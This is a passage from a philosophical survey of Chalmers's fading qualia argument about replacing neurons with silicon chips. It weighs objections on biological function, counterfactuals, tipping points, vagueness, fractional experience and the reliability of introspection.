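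But chance differences accumulate in an ordinary brain too. If one of Dave's neurons had happened to fire a millisecond later this morning, his brain activity would have been slightly different all day, and his headache would presumably have hurt just as much. Godfrey-Smith needs a difference that is systematic, such as chips learning differently from neurons, and also large. Suppose that Joe answers a few milliseconds later and forgets names slightly more often than Dave does, but still tells many shades of red apart and sincerely judges that his head is throbbing. If his experience has nearly gone, he is almost as badly mistaken as he was in Chalmers's version. To avoid that result, an opponent has to say either that the chips would change what Joe believes about his experiences, or that a small change in function can greatly weaken experience. Godfrey-Smith believes that the functional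 differences between a living brain and a computer are enormous. The items on the list make this plausible, but they don't establish that the differences would change Joe's beliefs about his headache.

Cao explains why the differences might be hard to engineer away. The examples philosophers use to show that one function can have many realizers tend to involve simple devices with a single purpose. In the brain, the same molecules and processes do several jobs at once, because existing parts took on new uses as it evolved. ATP, for instance, supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between them. A part that handled only the signals would leave out how the energy supply affects them. Cao draws an analogy with the brain's greyish pink colour, which does nothing for the brain. There may still be no set of green materials that could do everything the brain does, in which case a green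 duplicate would be impossible.

Cao points out that calculating all of this instead of building it would be difficult, because simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation. A chip would also have to calculate fast enough to keep up with the neighbouring cells. Cao is more optimistic about copying narrow abilities under restricted conditions, where far fewer of the brain's properties matter.

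Pelczar distinguishes Cao's position from Block's. Block thinks that biology may contribute something to consciousness beyond its function. He set aside his doubts about whether the chips were possible and still rejected the replacement argument. His objection was that it assumes experience cannot change while function stays the same, which is the point in dispute. Cao thinks biology matters because nothing else can perform a neuron's function. A silicon neuron that functioned perfectly would therefore refute Cao's view but not Block's.

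Seth also argues that a programmer can ignore the voltages inside a computer because engineers designed it so that only the ones and zeros they stand for affect the program. Nobody designed the brain that way, so whether its finer details can be ignored is partly an empirical question. Seth describes recent mathematical measures of how far a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted from its large-scale states alone. If spikes predicted later spikes as well as a full description of the cells did, chips that copied only spikes would look much more promising; otherwise, the chips would have to copy more of the cells' detail.

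He also argues from energy use. Digital computers spend energy on keeping every one a one and every zero a zero, which is why a program runs identically on different machines. Brains use so little energy that they probably do not work this way, and whatever they compute may be inseparable from the tissue that computes it. *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* (2022) likewise argues against the idea that minds can run on any material, citing trade-offs between energy and information. This is a strong reason to expect a digital copy to use a lot of energy, but a weaker reason to think one impossible, because an upload could draw far more power than a brain does. Seth accepts that a digital machine might simulate what brains do, but says that nobody could guarantee the simulation would be exact.

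### If nobody can build an isomorph

Chalmers can grant all of this without giving up organizational invariance, which is only a conditional claim about functional isomorphs. If silicon cannot do what neurons do, a silicon brain would not be an isomorph of Dave's, so it could not be a counterexample to the principle whether or not it felt anything. Chalmers gives this reply to people who suspect that neurons do something no computer can calculate. Cao agrees with this logic and describes her own argument as compatible with the principle.

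The reply is correct, but it is expensive for anyone who hopes to be uploaded. They need two claims:

1. Any functional isomorph of Dave has Dave's experiences.
2. Engineers can build a functional isomorph of Dave out of digital parts.

Chalmers's thought experiments support the claim that a functional isomorph of a conscious brain would be conscious, but not the claim that a digital upload would be such an isomorph. If the second claim is false, Dave could accept every step of the fading qualia argument and a company could still sell him an upload that talks enough like him to satisfy his family but feels nothing. This would not contradict the principle of organizational invariance, which applies only to isomorphs.

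The reply may also weaken the argument for the first claim. Chalmers is asking what the actual laws of nature allow. If those laws rule out the chips, they also rule out Joe, and it is unclear why Joe's beliefs would matter. Seth objects that "just imagining" a silicon brain tells us little about our world if there are good reasons to think such a brain cannot exist in it. Chalmers would answer that some obstacles are irrelevant. For example, the chips might not fit in the skull, but that would hardly show that experience depends on neurons. He adds that gradual replacement is surely possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but those systems might be two kinds of living tissue, which would not help someone considering a digital upload.

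A defender of uploading can argue that a coarser copy is good enough, which requires saying which details matter, or can propose different hardware. Both options are better than insisting on perfect chips. Godfrey-Smith does not rule out artificial minds, but he thinks they would need machines much more like nervous systems than present computers are. Those machines would perhaps not have to be alive or made of the same materials.

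Engineers are a long way from settling this question by experiment. By the end of 2024, researchers had mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and had simulated it with highly simplified neurons that lack most of the features listed above. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons. Cochlear implants do the work of sensory cells in the ear by stimulating the auditory nerve, so they do not replace any part of the brain. In May 2025, Gidon, Aru and Larkum judged in *Does neural computation feel like something?* that nobody could yet record and control the activity of large numbers of neurons in a human subject. Replacing neurons with chips would require at least that, along with a device that could permanently take over each cell's work.

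### From separate chips to a shared computer

Suppose the chips work, and a whole region of Dave's brain is silicon. An engineer could then replace two chips with one fast processor that calculates the state of one artificial neuron, stores the result in memory, calculates the state of the other, and sends out both results when they are due. This would change nothing outside the region. The engineer could keep merging chips this way until a single computer did the work of the entire region, which is the arrangement Moravec described.

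Shared-computer replacement makes some items on the list easier to handle. Separate chips would need to pass nitric oxide, or a signal standing in for it, to everything the gas would have reached. A shared computer can store the gas's concentration at each point as a number and update it with the rest of the simulation. Surgeons would still have to handle the chemistry wherever silicon meets living tissue, so the difficulty is greatest partway through the procedure and mostly disappears at the end.

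Moving from separate chips to a computer does, however, change the physical layout a great deal. With separate chips, each neuron has its own lasting device, and there is a lasting connection wherever two neurons were connected. In the computer, a neuron corresponds to some entries in memory, and the same few circuits carry out every interaction between neurons. Because of this difference, integrated information theory leads to different conclusions about consciousness in the two designs. Chalmers thinks the change makes no difference as long as it preserves the causal organization.

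His sequence of tiny people, which ends with one person keeping the state of every neuron on paper, makes the same change more gradually. A doorbell run by two clerks illustrates what survives the change. One press raises flag A, and a second press in a row raises flag B and rings the bell.

If one clerk is dismissed, the other can do both jobs by keeping a card with an entry for A and an entry for B, each marked on or off, and updating both every second. The clerk has to work out both new entries from the old ones before changing either. Otherwise, if someone presses the button once and the clerk changes A first, the clerk will then see that A is on and turn B on as well, so the bell will ring after one press instead of two. Even when the clerk follows this rule, the card matches the original doorbell only at the end of each second. Halfway through an update, it may show a combination that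 the doorbell never passes through.

With that precaution, the entries depend on each other just as the flags did. If a prankster secretly changes A from off to on, the next press will ring the bell. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, propose roughly this test: whether a system has lasting physical states of its own, and whether interfering with one changes what happens next as the original organization requires. They accept memory cells as well as separate circuits, so a shared computer could pass. A well-kept card should pass too, if the clerk counts as part of the system.

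Seth reports a stricter criterion, proposed by Derek Shiller, that parts should count only if they play their roles through causal powers of their own. An entry on a card does nothing until the clerk reads it. One could say the same of flag A, which affected the second clerk only because that clerk was watching. But each flag used to have its own clerk, and now one clerk handles both entries. The components and the dependencies between their states have survived, but the separate mechanisms that produced them have been merged into one. Chalmers's definition of functional organization includes only components, states and dependencies, so by that definition the organization survives the doubling-up. Someone who thinks the mechanisms matter will say that the definition leaves out something important.

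Speed is also a problem. If the last remaining person needed one second to update each record, a single pass through a hundred billion neurons would take more than three thousand years. Cao counts speed as part of function, because what people do depends on doing it in time. For Dave's body to stay at the basketball game, either the last person would have to work far faster than any human could, or the body and the game would have to slow down to match.

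### Playing a brain's activity back to it

The clerk's card passes the test because changing an entry would affect the entries that follow. A film of the card would show the same sequence of entries, but changing A in one frame would not affect the next. Functionalists need this distinction because without it, a recording of Dave's brain would count as having Dave's organization. Gidon, Aru and Larkum devised an experiment that makes the distinction look peculiar.

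The researchers simulated a tiny visual system with a light sensor, two input nodes and five neurons, each of which receives signals from three of the others. Green light activates both input nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates at most one node, and only one neuron fires. The network therefore has a response that only green light produces. The researchers recorded the voltage in every neuron while the light was green.

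They then played the recording back into the same neurons using a simulated voltage clamp. This common laboratory device measures a cell's voltage, compares it with a target and injects whatever current is needed to remove the difference. With the recording as the target, the neurons fired in the green pattern whatever the light was:

| Light during the replay | Neurons that would fire without the clamp | Neurons that fired | What the clamp did |
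|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All five | Supplied the currents that both input nodes would have supplied |
| Red | One | All five | Supplied the current missing from the inactive node |
| Green | All five | All five | Injected no current |

The important case is green light, when the clamp is on but never intervenes because the neurons are already firing in the recorded pattern. Each neuron fires because others made it fire, as it would if the clamp were off. Yet the network no longer distinguishes green from red, because the clamp would have forced the green pattern under red light too. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes only what would have happened under other lights. Someone who thinks the computation makes the subject conscious of green seems committed to saying that a device that does nothing can alter or abolish the experience.

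The researchers do not claim that five simulated neurons see green, and they invite readers to substitute any computation they think is sufficient for consciousness. In the simulation, the clamp stays idle when the light matches the recording, as expected of neurons that behave identically on every run. Living neurons are noisy and would vary between runs. The researchers acknowledge that a clamp on a real brain would hardly ever be idle, because it would have to replace the noise of the moment with the noise in the recording. The version of the puzzle in which the clamp stays idle therefore applies best to a system without noise, which a digital upload might be.

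A computationalist can reply that switching on the clamp physically changes the network, just as bolting a door changes what it would do if pushed, even while nobody pushes it. Kanai and Ma, who do not discuss this experiment, hold that a system implements a computation only if its states would change in the right way across a range of inputs and disturbances, not just in one run. By that standard, the clamped network no longer performs its original computation, and it would not be surprising if experience changed too. It is still strange that the way green looks to someone now should depend on what would have happened if the light had been red.

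Another reply is that the idle clamp does not change the experience. The five neurons keep all their own tendencies to respond, although the clamp can override them. If the relevant organization is that of the neurons, and the clamp is outside it, nothing relevant has changed while the clamp is idle. Gidon and colleagues object that shining a red light would reveal a different organization. But the light would show only that the neurons and the clamp together behave differently from the neurons alone. Gidon and colleagues compare their device with one in a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which an implant would force a man to commit an immoral act if he changed his mind about doing it. He never does, so the implant stays idle, and Frankfurt holds him responsible. A computationalist could similarly argue that an idle clamp does not affect consciousness, but would need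 a principled way to decide which devices, including replacement chips, count as part of a brain.

The experiment also bears on what the chips have to do. A chip that replayed the spikes one of Dave's neurons fired during the basketball game would send the right signals, provided the evening went exactly as recorded. A proper replacement must also match the responses the neuron would have made in situations that never arise. Gidon and colleagues point out that two materials can perform the same computation under ordinary conditions but diverge when the temperature, acidity or pressure changes. A chip might respond correctly to every pattern of spikes but not to a fever or an anaesthetic. Its designers could add sensors for these, though each addition would make the chip more like an artificial cell. If Chalmers says that only some of a neuron's unused responses matter, he must explain which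 ones, and that raises the same list of biological details again.

### Removing the unused responses, and removing the neurons

In 2002, Mark Bishop argued against making consciousness depend on counterfactuals, meaning what a brain's parts would have done in other circumstances. Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* presents this argument as a sequel to fading qualia. Suppose that Dave's brain is already silicon and that he is conscious. Engineers now replace the chips one by one with dummies that cannot respond to anything and only go through a predetermined series of states. As long as events go as planned, every dummy does what the chip would have done. Bishop argues that if experience cannot fade or stop suddenly in Chalmers's series, it should not do so here either, so the final brain, made entirely of dummies, must be conscious. In that case, counterfactuals do not matter.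 But without them, it is hard to explain why a rock, whose states also change in some order, isn't running the same program as a brain.

Together, the arguments of Bishop and of Gidon and colleagues present functionalists with a dilemma. If the responses that neurons would have given to other inputs matter to consciousness, switching on a clamp that changes no neuron's activity can change what someone experiences. If those responses don't matter, a recording may be conscious, and perhaps a rock as well.

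Chalmers says that a brain's ability to respond to different inputs matters. He answers Bishop that a wind-up brain would have lost its beliefs during the replacement. Mallah objects that the engineers could put dummies only in the visual areas, so that Dave's beliefs survived. Chalmers would then have to say either that Dave still sees or that he is wrong about seeing, as with a lookup table that takes over only the colour area. Mallah also objects that an opponent of silicon could borrow Chalmers's answer and say that chips gradually destroy beliefs while preserving behaviour. This argument is less convincing, because dummies remove the ability to respond to different inputs, which is plausibly related to having beliefs, whereas the original chips were supposed to preserve it.

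Mallah thinks the dummies are a distraction, and proposes removing neurons without replacing them, while feeding the remaining tissue the signals the missing parts would have sent so that it works as before. Mallah argues that as the brain shrinks, consciousness can neither stay the same nor vanish at a single step. It need not grow fainter either, because there can be less of it instead. For example, if a brain is adding 23 and 45 and the parts that handle the units are gone, the remainder still works out that two tens and four tens make six tens. It also registers that it has added two-digit numbers and did not need to carry a one, because the incoming signals are the usual ones. Similarly, a brain with no visual system could go on believing that it sees.

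On this view Bishop's series does not threaten functionalism, because a dummy contributes no more to consciousness than a gap does, and a brain that is half dummies is in effect half a brain. Mallah notes that an opponent of functionalism can say the same about silicon chips. Dave's experience would then shrink along with his living tissue until none was left. This differs from Joe's case, in which experience fades to pale pinks and faint twinges, but in both cases the subject is badly mistaken about how much he is experiencing.

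The comparison between chips and gaps depends on where the signals to the remaining tissue come from. A recording has to match everything the tissue is going to do, and its signals will be wrong as soon as the tissue does something else. If Dave is free to turn his head and look at the scoreboard, whatever supplies the signals has to work out what his missing neurons would have sent in response. That makes it a replacement for those neurons, so there is no longer a gap.

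## Whether experience could stop suddenly or become indeterminate

Chalmers allows only two ways for experience to disappear between Dave and a Robot that feels nothing. Either it fades over many replacements, or a single replacement ends it. Some philosophers think he dismissed the sudden ending too quickly. Others have looked for a third possibility, in which experience doesn't fade but no particular replacement ends it.

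### Laws without jumps

One objection to sudden loss is that a surgeon could then switch Dave's experience on and off with one neuron. Chalmers's stronger objection is that it would require a discontinuity in the fundamental laws of nature. He points out that in every fundamental law known so far, one quantity depends continuously on another, so a small enough change in the cause makes only a small change in the effect. Some systems do react dramatically to tiny changes, but he says this happens because many gradual dependencies add up to a steep one, which still passes through intermediate values. If experience depended on neurons in this way, its seemingly sudden loss would be very rapid fading.

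This objection is strongest against people who agree with Chalmers that separate laws connect physical states with experience. Someone who thinks that a headache simply is a certain kind of brain activity doesn't need such a law. For them, Dave's headache ends where the activity in his head stops being brain activity. They still have to say where that is, and any exact number of neurons looks arbitrary.

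### A tipping point for vividness

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that the point about continuity misses something. A system's behaviour from moment to moment can depend continuously on its circumstances even though the state it eventually settles into does not. Many systems spend most of their time close to that settled state, so it is often the one worth describing, and a minute change in circumstances can shift it a long way. They illustrate this with an equation for H, the vividness of a person's experience:

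dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

The left side is the rate at which vividness changes. L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values because the collapse happens at one.

Vividness stays constant when the right side equals zero, which happens at H = 0 and when H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2. The larger solution is a stable vivid state, to which H returns after a small disturbance. The smaller solution is a threshold below which experience fades towards nothing.

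| L | Vivid state | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | None | None |

As L falls from 0 to −0.25, the vivid state declines gradually from 1 to about 0.71. If L drops any further, the vivid state disappears and H falls toward zero, whatever its value. In this model the surgeon could not switch Dave's experience on and off with one neuron, because zero is also stable when L is negative. Putting the last neuron back after the collapse would not revive the experience. The surgeon would have to restore enough neurons to bring L back up to about zero.

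Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this, and say only that nobody should assume otherwise. He adds that H still passes through intermediate values as it falls, and that nobody can say whether it falls quickly or slowly without further assumptions. The equation supports this second point. With L at −0.26 and H at 0.71, vividness drops by only about 0.007 per unit of time, and the equation doesn't specify whether a unit is a millisecond or a year. The closer L is to the tipping point, the longer H takes to fall, and losing one neuron among billions would leave L very close to that point. As H falls, Joe's experience weakens while he goes on describing it as vivid, which is what Chalmers found incredible about fading.

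Taken literally, the equation also implies that H approaches zero without ever reaching it, so the patient would always remain very slightly conscious. One could try to avoid this by saying that only a stable state counts as experience. Mogensen replies that any vividness above zero implies that someone is conscious, whether or not it is about to change.

Real brains may well have tipping points, because neurons excite one another and their activity can build up or die away abruptly. But Dave's chips excite their neighbours just as his neurons did, so the surgery cannot push his network over such a point. Whatever tips in the model must be a feature of living tissue that does not affect how the network behaves. This would be unlike familiar sudden transitions. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, observes that when water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that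 one can, for example, cut a block out of it. In Dave's series, his functioning stays the same throughout. Schwitzgebel thinks that if consciousness could switch on or off without other important changes, it would hardly matter to what people think and do. Anyone who believes that Robot is a zombie has already accepted something close to that.

### Heaps and half-brains

Critics have compared the fading qualia argument to the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about heaps. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Applied repeatedly, these premises imply that a single grain is a heap. The parallel argument would be that Dave is conscious, that replacing one neuron never makes a conscious system unconscious, and that Robot must therefore be conscious.

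Chalmers denies that he argues this way. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that experience might decline along a continuum until a small change extinguishes the last faint trace. He objects to the middle of the continuum, where Joe would be wrong about nearly everything he feels, so he does not rely on the faulty step in the sorites paradox. But as grains are removed from a heap, there seem to be piles for which there is no fact about whether they are heaps, and Chalmers's two routes leave out this kind of indeterminacy. He considers intermediate systems with weaker experiences than Dave's, while Mogensen considers systems for which it is indeterminate whether they have any experience.

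His argument uses a common account of vague words. "Bald" is vague because nobody has settled how little hair a person must have to count as bald. Philosophers call the ways of making the word precise that fit how people use it its *permissible sharpenings*. According to supervaluationism, "Tom is bald" is true if every permissible sharpening makes it true and false if every one makes it false. If some make it true and others make it false, the statement is neither, which is called a *truth-value gap*. Some supervaluationists also allow *degrees of truth*, so that a statement is truer the more sharpenings make it true.

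"Brain activity" is vague too, because nobody has settled how much of an active system must consist of neurons for it to count as a brain. Suppose, for illustration, that the permissible sharpenings put the minimum anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. If Dave's experience of the basketball game is a pattern of brain activity, his series goes as follows:

| Neural tissue left | Dave's experience | A different experience | Any experience at all |
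|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Present | Absent | Present |
| 50% | Indeterminate | Absent | Indeterminate |
| 10% | Absent | Absent | Absent |

When half of Joe's neural tissue has been replaced, he has the same vivid experience as Dave under a sharpening that sets the minimum tissue needed at 40 percent, and no experience under one that sets it at 60 percent. No sharpening gives him a tepid pink. If the sharpenings are spread evenly between 30 and 70 percent, three quarters of them give Joe Dave's experience when 60 percent of the tissue is left, and a quarter do when 40 percent is left. As more tissue is replaced, it gradually becomes less true that Joe has the experience, without the experience ever becoming dull.

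Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold, keeping the shape the same. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but it is determinate throughout that no bronze of any other philosopher does. Similarly, the pattern of activity in Dave's head never turns into a different pattern, but it becomes less clear that the pattern belongs to a brain.

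This also explains how Joe can talk as he does without being a conscious person who has lost touch with his own experience. On each sharpening, he either has a throbbing headache and reports it correctly or has no experience at all, like Robot. If he insists that he is definitely conscious, he is wrong, but people who think Robot is a zombie already believe that Robot makes the same mistake. Chalmers's evidence about how well people judge their own experiences comes from people who are definitely conscious, and nobody has a sample of people who are not definitely conscious for comparison.

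The account also avoids sudden loss, though not completely. For any two neighbouring systems in the series, the statement that the first has Dave's experience and the second does not is true only on sharpenings that draw the line between them, so it is never true on all sharpenings. But every sharpening draws the line somewhere. A supervaluationist therefore has to accept that some replacement ends the experience, while denying that it is true of any particular replacement that it does so. Mogensen acknowledges this consequence and offers a separate defence of sudden loss for readers who find it troubling.

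### Ever-fainter handwriting

That defence is also meant for epistemicists, who think vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. In their view, one particular number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, and one neuron separates a brain from something that is not quite a brain. If Dave's experience is a kind of brain activity, replacing that neuron ends it.

Mogensen asks the reader to imagine writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence. The writing gets fainter, but the last sentence still describes socks as bright as those in the first. The pencil marks are a vehicle, and the bright socks are part of their content. A vehicle can deteriorate gradually while its content stays the same, until the vehicle suddenly has no content.

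Experiences also represent things. Dave's experience of a yellow triangle on a player's jersey is presumably neither yellow nor triangular. So the state in his head that represents the triangle could deteriorate with each neuron replacement while still representing the same bright yellow. Joe would have trouble noticing, because people usually learn about an experience by attending to what it represents. For example, someone who tries to examine their experience of a blue sky ends up examining the sky.

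This makes a sudden ending look less mysterious, since fading handwriting breaks no law of nature. But the comparison fits Joe's experience of the jersey better than his headache. Attending to a headache means attending to how much it hurts, and it is not obvious that the hurting is part of what the experience represents. Philosophers who think every felt quality is a matter of representation can treat pain like colour. Others will suspect that a deteriorating pain would hurt less. Joe would then be overstating his headache again, which was the original problem.

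### Replacing the visual neurons first

So far the order of the replacements has not mattered. But suppose surgeons first replace all the neurons that carry visual information, then stop. Many people who think experience is brain activity would say that Joe can still hear the crowd and feel his headache but no longer sees anything. If so, he is definitely conscious and definitely blind, yet he enthusiastically describes the uniforms. Chalmers's argument then applies fully to Joe, because his blindness is not indeterminate.

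Mogensen therefore needs to deny that Joe's visual experience can disappear on its own. He appeals to *phenomenal holism*, the view that each part of a person's experience at a given moment is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. If the whole experience is a brain-wide pattern of activity, the neurons involved in Joe's headache produce a headache only as part of a larger pattern that counts as brain activity. So Joe has the whole of Dave's experience, or none of it, or it is indeterminate whether he has it.

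People who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex still have other experiences. Mogensen says this is because their remaining neurons form a complete pattern of their own, which contains no visual information. Joe's neurons belong to a pattern that still contains visual information, which the silicon supplies.

This has two odd consequences. If the visual neurons make up only a small part of the brain, the whole pattern still clearly counts as brain activity, so Joe sees the uniforms exactly as Dave does even though all his visual processing is done in silicon. Someone who holds a biological theory of consciousness would have to accept that chips can do all the visual work in a conscious person, provided that enough of the rest of the brain is alive. If the visual neurons make up a large part, Joe's headache may become indeterminate even though no surgeon has touched the neurons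 involved in it. Unplugging the visual chips would then make him an ordinary blind patient with a definite headache. Neither result is contradictory, but both would surprise people drawn to biological theories by the thought that silicon cannot feel anything.

Mogensen regards holism as plausible but controversial. One reason to accept it is that it explains why everything a person experiences at a given moment seems to belong to a single overall experience. Chalmers accepts holism, with some caveats, which makes it awkward for him to rely on the visual case.

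If holism is false, Mogensen's answer fails for that case, but Chalmers may still be in difficulty. Some of the best evidence against holism supports local theories of consciousness, such as Victor Lamme's, in which activity confined to areas at the back of the brain can produce visual experience even if it doesn't reach the parts a person uses to report what they see. Local theories therefore suggest that healthy people may have experiences they cannot accurately judge, and Chalmers's case against Joe assumes that this does not normally happen. A critic of Mogensen would do better to reject holism for some other reason. Geoffrey Lee gave such an argument in 2014 and also argued that experience could have independently conscious parts even on theories that tie it to brain-wide activity. Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections.

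### Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it hard to believe that there could be no fact about whether someone is conscious. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light at all. He accepts that experience comes in degrees of intensity but denies that the statement that someone is conscious comes in degrees of truth. Mogensen's account requires that statement to be neither true nor false in the middle of the series.

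Simon argues that for every borderline case of a vague word, some description would show a competent speaker what makes it borderline. In some contexts, for instance, a speaker who learns that a man is 5 feet 10 inches tall can see that he is a borderline case of "tall". But a complete inventory of Joe's neurons and chips would not show anyone that he is a borderline case of "conscious", because people can conceive of a zombie that fits the same inventory and definitely has no experience. Descriptions of drowsiness or very quiet sounds would not show a borderline case either, since they are compatible with experience stopping at an exact moment. Simon concludes that consciousness has no borderline cases.

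Schwitzgebel replies that this shows at most that people's concept of consciousness is limited. In 1500, people might have thought that "alive" had a sharp boundary. They knew too little about living things to describe the borderline cases, but the cases existed anyway. He thinks borderline consciousness seems inconceivable because people try to conceive of it by imagining what it would be like, and in a borderline case there is nothing that it is determinately like. He compares this to looking at a crowd through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald, which would hide everyone who is borderline bald, however many there were.

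His positive argument for in-between cases is that the alternatives are worse: nothing is conscious, everything is, or there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems. Most scientific theories connect consciousness with something that comes in degrees, such as how widely information spreads through the brain, and a sharp line at any one degree would be arbitrary. Integrated information theory is an exception, since it draws sharp boundaries. Possible in-between cases include snails, human fetuses at some stage, and people falling into dreamless sleep.

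A defender of sharp lines can say that the first step into consciousness is tiny. A visual field might shrink to a single grey dot before vanishing. Schwitzgebel calls this the luminous penny view, because owning one penny is definitely different from owning nothing, though the difference has almost no practical effect. He doubts that a creature of middling complexity would have so little experience. A lizard has elaborate eyesight, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a dot. The view also offers no alternative to fading in Dave's series, because Dave's experience would have to dwindle almost to nothing before it stopped.

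Michael Tye found both sides convincing. In a 2021 book that Schwitzgebel discusses, he argued that consciousness must be vague if it is physical, but that people cannot conceive of borderline cases. His solution separates consciousness from what he calls consciousness*, an intrinsic property that all matter has and is never vague. It can be vague whether matter with this property is arranged in the right way to make a conscious creature. Silicon would have consciousness* too, so Tye's solution gives no reason to think that chips are the wrong material.

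Schwitzgebel has the stronger argument about whether borderline cases are possible. Our failure to imagine them is weak evidence against them, because we couldn't imagine them in the relevant way even if they were common. But this does not show that Joe is a borderline case. A snail has only part of many of the abilities that theories associate with consciousness, while Joe has all of them in full and only his material has changed. A functionalist can accept that snails are borderline and still say that Joe is as conscious as Dave. Mogensen's argument shows that someone who already holds a biological theory can describe Joe without making him a conscious person who misjudges his own experience, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt such a theory.

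### The same experience, but less of it

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, describes another way for Joe's experience to diminish without becoming dull. He first argues that making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain doubles the amount of pain, even though the two pains feel exactly alike. If duplicates added no pain, copying a suffering brain would do no harm. Nobody could ever bring about any pain in an infinite universe either, because every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere in it already.

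He then argues that the quantity of experience need not be a whole number. In his example, running a certain program on a reliable computer produces a headache, and an engineer builds the same computer from parts that give the correct output only 99 percent of the time. A run of 1,000 independent operations would still go exactly right by luck about once in 23,000 attempts, and the argument concerns only these lucky runs. With reliable parts, the computer carries out the program and there is a headache. With parts that behave completely at random, it only appears to carry out the program, and Bostrom thinks there is no headache. He says it would be arbitrary to pick an exact degree of reliability between these extremes at which the headache vanishes, and that no part of the headache is a better candidate for disappearing than any other. He concludes that an intermediate computer might produce,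 say, 0.85 of a headache.

Someone with 0.3 of a headache would feel just what someone with a whole one feels. There would be less pain only in the sense that one person's headache involves less pain than two people's identical headaches. If Joe's experience diminished in this way, he would still see bright colours and feel his head throb, and he would be right to say so. Bostrom's Joe keeps every part of his experience, whereas Mallah's shrinking brain loses one part after another.

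However, Bostrom gives no reason to think that chips would reduce the quantity of experience. His cases involve unreliable parts or partly separated computers, whereas Joe's chips are as dependable as the neurons they replaced. He also assumes in those cases that a suitably programmed computer is conscious, which anyone who thinks silicon is the wrong material would reject. An opponent of organizational invariance could borrow the idea of fractional experience, but would need another explanation for why silicon produces less of it. Bostrom says only that the possibility of fractional experience undermines one argument for the principle, and allows that the principle may still be true.

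Mogensen thinks the proposal also leaves the end of the series unexplained. If every reduction in quantity preserves the character of the experience, then Robot has the experience too. If the last reduction removes it, a vivid experience disappears in one step. A defender could answer that the last step removes almost nothing, perhaps a hundred-billionth of a headache, so the quantity never jumps. That would satisfy Chalmers's requirement that one magnitude depend continuously on another. But it is much less clear what a hundred-billionth of a headache would be if it throbbed as badly as a whole one.

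## Whether a rational person could fail to notice fading experience

On either Mogensen's account of vague boundaries or Bostrom's account of fractional headaches, Joe need not be wrong about his own experience. Someone who accepts neither account but still thinks that silicon feels nothing has to say that Joe feels a slight twinge and sincerely calls it a throbbing headache. Chalmers's argument against fading qualia depends on the premise that a sane, attentive person could not be so wrong.

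### What the premise says

Chalmers's premise allows for ordinary mistakes. It is roughly that a conscious person who has the concepts needed to describe their experience, reasons normally, is paying attention and has no mental disorder can judge their present experience without being badly wrong. A dog may be unable to judge how bad its headache is, but it lacks the concepts. The premise also allows someone to miss a slight darkening of a red wall, which is a small error, or to misremember last year's toothache, which is not a present experience. Joe meets all the conditions and would still be badly wrong about what he is experiencing now.

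One could hold the premise as a conceptual truth. On this view, part of what it means for an experience to have a certain quality is that the person having it can tell, so Joe is as impossible as a married bachelor. Chalmers mentions a view of this kind, calls it controversial and does not rely on it. Such a view would be hard to establish. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) discusses the related claim that anyone who has an experience is in a position to know about it. He argues that if the concept of consciousness entailed this claim, the entailment should be about as obvious as the fact that rectangles have four sides, yet many philosophers and psychologists deny the claim. He admits that this argument is not conclusive, since some entailments are hard to spot.

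Chalmers instead treats the premise as a regularity that people have observed. But exceptions might be unobservable. Schwitzgebel points out that people can only examine the experiences they know about. Concluding from these that all experiences are knowable would be like concluding from the regulars at a masonic lodge that everyone is a freemason. Similarly, if people sometimes misjudged their experiences and gave no outward sign of it, nobody would have a record of it.

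It is also unclear how anyone could check the regularity independently. A psychologist can test whether a man who claims to see two shades of red can sort cards by shade, and whether his reports change when the cards or his brain activity change. Healthy people do well on such tests, but Joe would do exactly as well as Dave. The tests support the claim that people's reports match how their brains are working, which everyone agrees is true of Joe. They support a claim about experience only if experience goes along with the brain's workings, which both sides accept for living brains but dispute for Joe's.

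Schwitzgebel adds that healthy people disagree about large features of their own experience. Some say they constantly feel their feet in their shoes and hear the hum of distant traffic. Others say they experience only the one or few things they are attending to. About a century ago, some researchers reported that nearly everything they saw looked double, and that people overlook this because they attend only to the point where their eyes converge. Schwitzgebel finds this very hard to believe, but most of his graduate students came to agree after reading the literature. Taken as claims about people in general, these reports cannot all be right, so some sane and careful observers are badly wrong about what experience is like.

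These examples should reduce anyone's confidence in introspection, but they are not much like Joe's case. They mostly concern things at the edge of attention, whereas Joe is attending to his headache and is still wrong about how much it hurts.

### A patient who notices but cannot say so

Searle imagines a patient who is horrified to find himself going blind, but whose true beliefs about this have no effect on what he says or does. If such a case were possible, Chalmers would have no grounds for saying that a person with fading experience must be mistaken about it.

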